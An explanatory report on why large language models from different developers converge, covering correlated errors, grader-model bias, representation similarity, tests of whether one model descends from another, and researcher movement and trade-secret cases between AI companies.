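Two accurate models agree on most questions because most of their answers are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly and so agree on at least 81% by chance. Wrong answers are more informative because a question usually has several of them, and two unrelated models should often choose different ones.

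On a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, model A answers 800 correctly and model B answers 700. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the questions, and on a third of those they would choose the same wrong option.

| Outcome | Expected if unrelated | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 620 |
| Only one right | 380 | 260 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 40 | 48 |
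| Both wrong, same answer | 20 | 72 |

The two models both fail on 120 questions, compared with the 60 expected by chance, which may only mean that some questions are hard for everyone. They also give the same wrong answer on 72 of those 120 questions, or 60%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Difficulty alone doesn't explain that agreement.

Goel and colleagues combine both kinds of likeness in a single measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

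expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models assign to the correct answer. If the models in the example are certain of every answer, the expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 ÷ 3 = 0.58. The observed agreement is 0.692, so CAPA is 0.112 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.27. A value of 0 means the models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy, and 1 is the maximum.

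CAPA also uses each model's probabilities, not just its final choice. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their final choices differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using recorded answers from Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open models and Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They used a regression to estimate how strongly this agreement is associated with a shared developer, a shared base architecture and higher accuracy.

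| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong choices were random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |
| Extra agreement, same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement, same architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Extra agreement, both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

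Models from the same company may share data, methods and even weights, so the company effect could come from any of these. But the effect is small compared with how much models agree beyond chance overall. Most of that agreement exists between models from different companies, so it must come from something not specific to one company, such as common web text, distillation or the questions themselves.

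Goel and colleagues, using CAPA, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This looks like convergence, but it could happen without the models influencing each other. An accurate model fails only on the harder questions, and these may be the ones with the most tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both found the true answer would count as sharing an error.

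On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the business AI company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, and the average pair agreed on 60%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models, but training on the same web text is unlikely to explain such close agreement. The two are more likely to be the same model or lightly modified versions of one, though the answers alone can't prove it.

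Models that grade other models could also spread errors. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A developer that used a rival's model to grade answers during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing, could therefore make its own model's mistakes more like those of the rival's model without collecting any of that model's answers. Goel and colleagues did not measure the effect of training on such marks.

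### Tempting options and favourite letters

The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. If 70% of mistaken models choose one option, 20% another and 10% the third, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. Helm's 60% would then be only slightly above chance.

Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for tempting wrong options in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer each question in ten benchmarks five times. For each of the 703 pairs, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. Agreement generally remained above this stricter baseline, so tempting options explain only some of the shared errors.

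They also tested whether models that write alike fail alike. Each model wrote 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and a file-compression program measured the distance between two models' texts, x and y:

distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

C is the length of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined. If the texts share many patterns, the compression program can use the first to shorten the second, and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation on texts with their bytes shuffled, and removed the part of the distance that came from byte frequencies alone.

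Agreement on wrong answers, where 0 is chance, averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least. The relationship is modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning), but its direction was the same on all ten benchmarks. Since the writing prompts were unrelated to the test questions, the link suggests a cause that shapes the whole model, such as common training text, similar post-training or a common teacher model. The study does not establish which.

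The format of multiple-choice tests can also make models appear to share gaps in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, only a marginal excess remained, which Ali traced to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

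### Forecasts by three companies' models

Forecasting avoids answer letters and offers a direct comparison of three leading American developers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The site had already settled all of them. Each model gave a probability between 0 and 1, and its error was

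error = forecast − outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no

Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro compares these correlations with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect one oracle with some noise. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but the average correlation was still 0.78 without the 154 questions where that seemed likely.

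These correlations are less striking than they look, because the same outcome goes into both errors. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and choose their numbers independently. The correlation between their errors would be

variance of outcomes ÷ (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

If half the questions end in yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If each forecaster's numbers have a standard deviation of 0.25, their variance is 0.0625, and the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0.25 ÷ 0.3125 = 0.80, even when their forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes. The three models did better than this, with mean squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Still, a correlation of about 0.8 alone is not a sign of a common origin. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

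Spiro's evidence on the direction of the errors is better. All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their bias also varied across five subject areas much as human forecasters' bias did on questions settled before ChatGPT came out (a correlation of 0.87). This suggests that the models picked up the bias from human writing, which fits shared training data better than a bias that began with one company's model and spread by distillation. But five subject areas are very few, and the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Spiro names overlapping training data, tuning with human feedback and the common transformer design as possible causes but does not separate their effects.

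### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layers use. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's idea that what people see are shadows of one underlying reality. The hypothesis is that as networks grow and improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their design, training data or kind of input, because they all model the same reality. If this is right, laboratories would end up with similar models even if they never learned from each other.

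Comparing two language models is a poor test of the hypothesis, because they were trained on much of the same text. Huh and colleagues therefore also compared language models with image models, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the image model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of picture-caption pairs that appear in both lists. Stronger language models scored higher.

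The other common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the representations at once. X and Y are tables of two models' numbers, with a row for each input and every column shifted to average zero:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The symbol ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 when one model's representations are a rotated or rescaled version of the other's. Huh and colleagues also tried CKA, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes them as finding only "a very weak trend of alignment between models".

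*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size inflates similarity scores in two ways. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA between unrelated tables rises as the tables get wider, so larger models look more alike. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that means 768 comparisons, and each additional comparison makes a high best score more likely by chance.

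To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the rows of one table so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and recalculated the score many times. They then counted only the part of the real score that exceeded the shuffled scores. The convergence in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. Nearest-neighbour agreement survived, although the distances between neighbours did not match. Image and language models thus tend to represent the same things as similar, but not to the same degree.

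Even that agreement may be coarse. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items. The agreement between an image model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which is still far above chance. Where the models disagree, the image model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with others about the same make. The rise in agreement with stronger language models also levelled off for recent models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories, not a common representation.

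Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two image models, kept their agreement in the larger set. The objection therefore shows that the best evidence for a common-world explanation is weaker than it first seemed, but not that language models differ from each other. Whether two models count as similar also depends on the measure, so *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what they share by the full set of criteria on which they match, instead of by a single score.

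### Trained and untrained networks

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 open-weight language models on 800 problems and found that they were less similar to one another than untrained networks, whose weights are random numbers, were. If learning about the same world made models alike, training should have had the opposite effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) made the same comparison for a single pair, Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B and Google's FLAN-T5, and the result depended on the measure. In the table, 1 means complete similarity.

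| Study | Measure | Untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang | Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design, which processes inputs similarly even before training, and that training then makes models less alike. That would make common methods the main cause of the similarity. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversed CKA result to a few very large numbers in trained models, which dominate the calculation. Nearest-neighbour scores are less sensitive to these numbers because they depend only on rank.

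This doesn't settle the matter, because Usama and Chang's nearest-neighbour scores agree with their CKA scores. The studies also differ in their models and inputs. Cárdenas Piepereit used short lists of word pairs and two networks with different designs. FLAN-T5 reads text in both directions, while Qwen2 reads it only forwards. Usama and Chang had only 800 problems for representations of well over a thousand numbers each, and Gröger and colleagues found that chance inflates CKA under these conditions.

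Similar representations are also a poor predictor of whether two models will give the same answer. In Usama and Chang's study, pairs of models had a higher CKA when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). CKA fell from 0.875 in the earlier layers, which process the question, to 0.274 in the later layers, which produce the answer. It was also higher on problems that most of the models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830).

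Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. This would be consistent with independent convergence, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result and say it needs a separate test.

An experiment with artificial languages gives the common-world explanation its clearest support. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, generated sentences in two languages from a tree of rules. The languages shared the upper levels of the tree, which stand for meaning, but differed in the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and surface grammar. They trained a separate transformer on each language, so neither was trained on the other's text or outputs. The networks still developed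 similar representations of translated sentences, mostly in the middle layers, and these were more similar when the languages shared more levels.

Doshi and colleagues explain this by working out the best way to predict the next word, which is to infer the hidden upper levels from the words so far and then work back down to the next word. Two networks that do this well will represent the same hidden levels halfway through this computation. The experiment shows that a common hidden structure is enough to make separately trained models similar, but GPT-4 and Claude were also trained on much of the same text, so it doesn't show how much of their similarity comes from hidden structure.

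### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company could also take a rival's weights, train them a little further and present the result as its own. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this that needs only the ability to prompt the models. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child and a set of control models known not to be the parent, and records the next token each model predicts. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they predict the same token.

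Suppose the child matches the suspected parent on 70% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control model on 62%. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.021, so the gap of 0.08 is 3.8 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The test result is positive only if the child matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches every control model, and the threshold is stricter when there are more controls. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants.

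The method relies on unrelated models being clearly less alike than parent and child, but training on common data can make unrelated models just as alike. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. Pythia-1.4b and its twin are open models trained separately on the same text, except that the developers removed duplicate passages from the twin's copy. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while Pythia-1.4b and a true descendant, made by training it further, agreed on only 77.1%. Other unrelated models agreed on 49% to 65%. Nikolić and colleagues' method would wrongly declare the twins parent and child, and would put the probability that chance produced the result at about one in 100,000.

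Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test gets round this by using the order of the training data. A language model remembers the examples it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the order is random and unique to one training run. The test measures

rank correlation between (probability the suspect model gives to each example) and (position of that example in the original run)

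A model from another run should show no correlation, even if it trained on the same text. Similarities in the models' data, methods or the world they describe therefore can't produce false positives beyond the small rate that the test's threshold allows. The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but reliably detectable with enough examples. In tests of more than 40 descendants of the open Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The test also indicated that one widely used Pythia model had trained on a different version of its data from the one listed in its documentation.

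Only someone who has the original training order can run the test, which for closed models means the developer. Further training that badly damages a copy can hide its origin. The test also needs many queries, though Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated the cost at about $180 at the 2025 prices of one small OpenAI model.

Neither test has been shown to detect the kind of copying at issue between American and Chinese developers. Both studies examined models built from another model's weights, whereas a developer that distils a rival trains its own base model on the rival's answers. The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, for example, should look like descendants of Qwen, although their reasoning came from R1. A trace of the rival's training order might pass to the new model through the rival's answers, but it could also arrive through AI-written text on the web, as OpenAI's answers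 reached DeepSeek's base model.

OpenAI and Anthropic could run the training-order test on the open weights of DeepSeek or Moonshot, since they know the order of their own data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer let outsiders check the result by disclosing the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A clear positive result would show that the suspect model was not independent of the developer's own, but a negative result would not rule out distillation.

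## Career records: people moving between developers

The evidence for this channel comes from career histories and court files, because comparing models cannot reveal that a researcher changed employers.

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge of which ideas worked and which failed. DeepSeek's comparison of 8-bit with 16-bit training, for example, took a great deal of computing, but an engineer who had seen the same comparison elsewhere could have told a new employer the result in one sentence. Researchers also bring the practical skill of keeping a large training job running, such as knowing which warnings matter and when to restart after a hardware failure.

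### Where the founders came from

Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who were lead authors on the 2020 scaling laws paper. Mistral's three founders were Arthur Mensch, who had co-written the Chinchilla paper at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on the first Llama model at Meta. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced xAI in July 2023 with a team of about a dozen people from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere.

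Mistral released Mistral Large about ten months after its founding, and xAI released Grok 3 after 19 months. Neither company started with an older model or a working cluster. Their speed is the best evidence that experienced people help a new company reach the frontier sooner, although both could also raise a lot of money and use published methods. Experience did not guarantee success, since two founders of Inflection AI, which fell short of the frontier, had also come from DeepMind.

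### Hiring and retention

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to find how many of a company's new employees were still there at the end of their second year. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki, a British data company, tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies and counted how many people joined for each one who left.

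| Company | SignalFire: still there after two years | Nolan: joiners per leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12 (spring 2023), about 2 (summer 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta, whole company for retention | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire found that OpenAI lost a third of its new employees within two years. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and that the ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

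Size may explain some of this imbalance. If a laboratory of 3,000 people and one of 500 each lose 2% of their staff to the other every year, 60 people move one way and 10 the other. That is a ratio of 6 to 1, even though employees of both are equally likely to move. SignalFire mentions no correction for size in its note on methods, and it acknowledges that people may omit dates from their LinkedIn profiles or get them wrong.

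Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan, so three in five joined one of these direct rivals. DeepMind also hired throughout. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, which Zeki counts as a net loss, but if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

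Meta recruited most aggressively. It set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, after Llama 4 disappointed. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* describes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally making offers to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers, arguing that this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. According to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), two engineers joined Meta for each one who left in the year to August.

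Meta's hiring campaign would be a useful test of how much knowledge new staff bring, because Meta was well behind the frontier and hired many people from the leading developers at once. But the campaign came too late to explain the similar models of 2023 to mid-2025, and Meta released no flagship model from the new unit before the end of 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI was still waiting to see what the hiring would achieve.

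Data on moves between developers also leave cause and effect unclear. Anthropic may have improved because it attracted people from OpenAI and DeepMind, or it may have attracted them because it was improving. SignalFire suggests that engineers like to work for companies whose products they use, and mentions Claude's popularity with developers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which projects each person had worked on and whether the new employer's methods changed after they arrived. LinkedIn profiles and staff counts don't contain that information.

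Secrecy may even have increased movement between developers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's staff flows worsened at the same time as the rules tightened. If researchers left for rivals because they could no longer publish, they took with them knowledge of the methods that the policy kept out of journals. Current and former staff gave other reasons for leaving too, including pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

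### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek's capabilities are hard to explain by migration from American laboratories. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) listed everyone credited on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to early 2025 and looked up each person in OpenAlex, a public catalogue that links researchers to the institutions on their publications. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

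| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors credited | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 authors with an American affiliation in the first study, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Nine had spent five years or more, and three of them still had a post there. Zegart and Johnston see the American institutions as stepping stones that prepared researchers to work in China.

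The 65 American institutions in these records are mostly universities and hospitals. Google, with one author, is the only developer of frontier models among them; OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do not appear. OpenAlex lists Google as that author's current employer, so the author may well have left DeepSeek for Google. The American experience in these records is therefore nearly all academic, and companies did not keep their unpublished training methods at universities.

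Even the academic figure is probably too high. The list includes a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a charity for infants, which are unlikely to have employed so many language-model engineers. The two available studies of DeepSeek's staff also contradict each other about Zhenda Xie, one of 31 people credited on all five papers. Zegart and Johnston report that Xie spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a society for optics research. Allen (2025) found in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* that Xie had studied entirely in China.

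OpenAlex has probably merged Xie with a namesake. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, write that common names, abbreviations and spelling differences make scholars hard to tell apart. *The myth of the academic superstar*, a white paper on citation databases, describes seemingly prolific academics who are actually dozens or even hundreds of people with the same name. Such errors add foreign affiliations to people who never left China, so the true share of DeepSeek authors with purely Chinese careers is probably above 55%.

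OpenAlex also misses any job or internship that produced no paper. Not every author designed models. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance.

Allen searched for people's own websites and profiles, which avoided confusing researchers who share a name. He looked for 31 DeepSeek researchers, mostly core contributors, and found where 22 of them had studied. Every core contributor to R1 whom he could trace had taken all their degrees in China. Two people who worked on a vision model had doctorates from abroad, one from Texas and the other from Australia, and the latter had also interned at Nvidia. The sample is small, and the nine people he couldn't trace may differ from the rest. But the result agrees with the statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas.

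Allen did find a link between DeepSeek's staff and one American company, Microsoft. Of 13 academic advisers he identified, four had worked at Microsoft Research, three of them at its Asian laboratory. A student can learn from American researchers there without leaving China. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but these records contain no evidence that researchers at the Asian laboratory knew how OpenAI trained GPT-4 or o1.

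DeepSeek nevertheless came within a point of GPT-4 after 14 months and released a reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview. If hiring from the leaders were necessary for a short lag, DeepSeek should have been much slower. Its engineers must have obtained what they needed from papers, their own experiments, other companies' models, or colleagues from other Chinese laboratories, whose moves neither study tracked.

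### Chinese researchers in the United States

DeepSeek might have been an exception, and other Chinese companies might have relied more on people returning from America. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tested this by tracking researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of the 675 people sampled, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries.

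The ten included two founders of companies, two leaders of AI work at large technology companies and five professors. Yang Zhilin, one of the founders, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Even a small number of moves can therefore matter a great deal if the right person is among those moving. But a doctorate mainly teaches a student to do research that will be published, so Yang's career is better evidence for the spread of skill and public knowledge than of company secrets.

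The sample misses anyone who returned before 2019 or arrived afterwards. It also covers only people who publish at NeurIPS, and The Economist notes that Chinese scientists have stronger career reasons to publish there, while leading American talent increasingly works in secretive laboratories. The same article reports that a leaked staff list for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory described half the staff as being from China. So more of the recorded movement of Chinese researchers has strengthened American developers than Chinese ones.

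### What the courts found

Among career records, only trade-secret cases contain information about what a person took. Two concern frontier developers, and neither established that a rival had used stolen material.

On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that it had poached xAI employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. OpenAI (2025) denied this in its answer to the court and said it recruited lawfully. Its lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any secret. They said the case rested on "inevitable disclosure", a doctrine California does not recognise, which holds that a former employee cannot help using an old employer's secrets in a new job.

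Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that the complaint pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI around the same time. She thought the allegations might support claims against some of those employees, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). In June she dismissed the amended complaint for good, reasoning that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

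Because the case ended before trial, no court decided whether the former employees took anything or whether OpenAI benefited. The law firm Beck Reed Riden adds in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that xAI would have found it hard to prove that OpenAI had used a stolen secret. These rulings also did not decide xAI's separate suit against an engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. Judge Lin's reasoning is more useful than the accusations for explaining convergence, because it confirms that a company may lawfully ask new staff about their previous work. This is probably how most knowledge would pass between developers.

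A jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while preparing to start an AI company in China. The files described Google's TPU and GPU systems, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

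In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out part of the verdict in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He overturned the espionage convictions but found enough evidence for the theft convictions, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Ding is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the United States has sanctioned his business network.

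The court found that Ding took the files. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, his lawyer told the jury that Ding had "never used them", never transferred them and never tried to sell them. No frontier model from 2023 to 2025 came from Ding's company. The case shows that an employee could take a detailed description of a leading developer's infrastructure, but it does not show that a rival caught up this way.

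### Talk between employees

Researchers can also pass on knowledge without changing jobs. Employees of rival companies may meet at conferences, through former colleagues or, in San Francisco, in their own neighbourhoods, and hearing that an approach is not worth trying could save someone months of work. Epoch AI lists gossip among researchers as one way that methods spread from the leaders, and suggests that knowledge passing between firms in the same region probably helps the rich companies clustered around San Francisco most. Its report of how quickly Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model came by word of mouth, so at least some news of internal projects, accurate or not, gets out this way.

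No study has measured how much technical detail such conversations contain, and they leave no records to count. Comparing companies by location is a crude way to check their effect. If local talk were a major cause of short lags, companies near San Francisco should have followed the leaders more closely than distant ones. In the 2025 benchmark records, Meta, whose headquarters are in Silicon Valley, was seven months behind, while Alibaba, in Hangzhou, was three months behind. Mistral, in Paris, was eight months behind, but its distance from California may have had little to do with that, because it had far less money than Meta or Alibaba.
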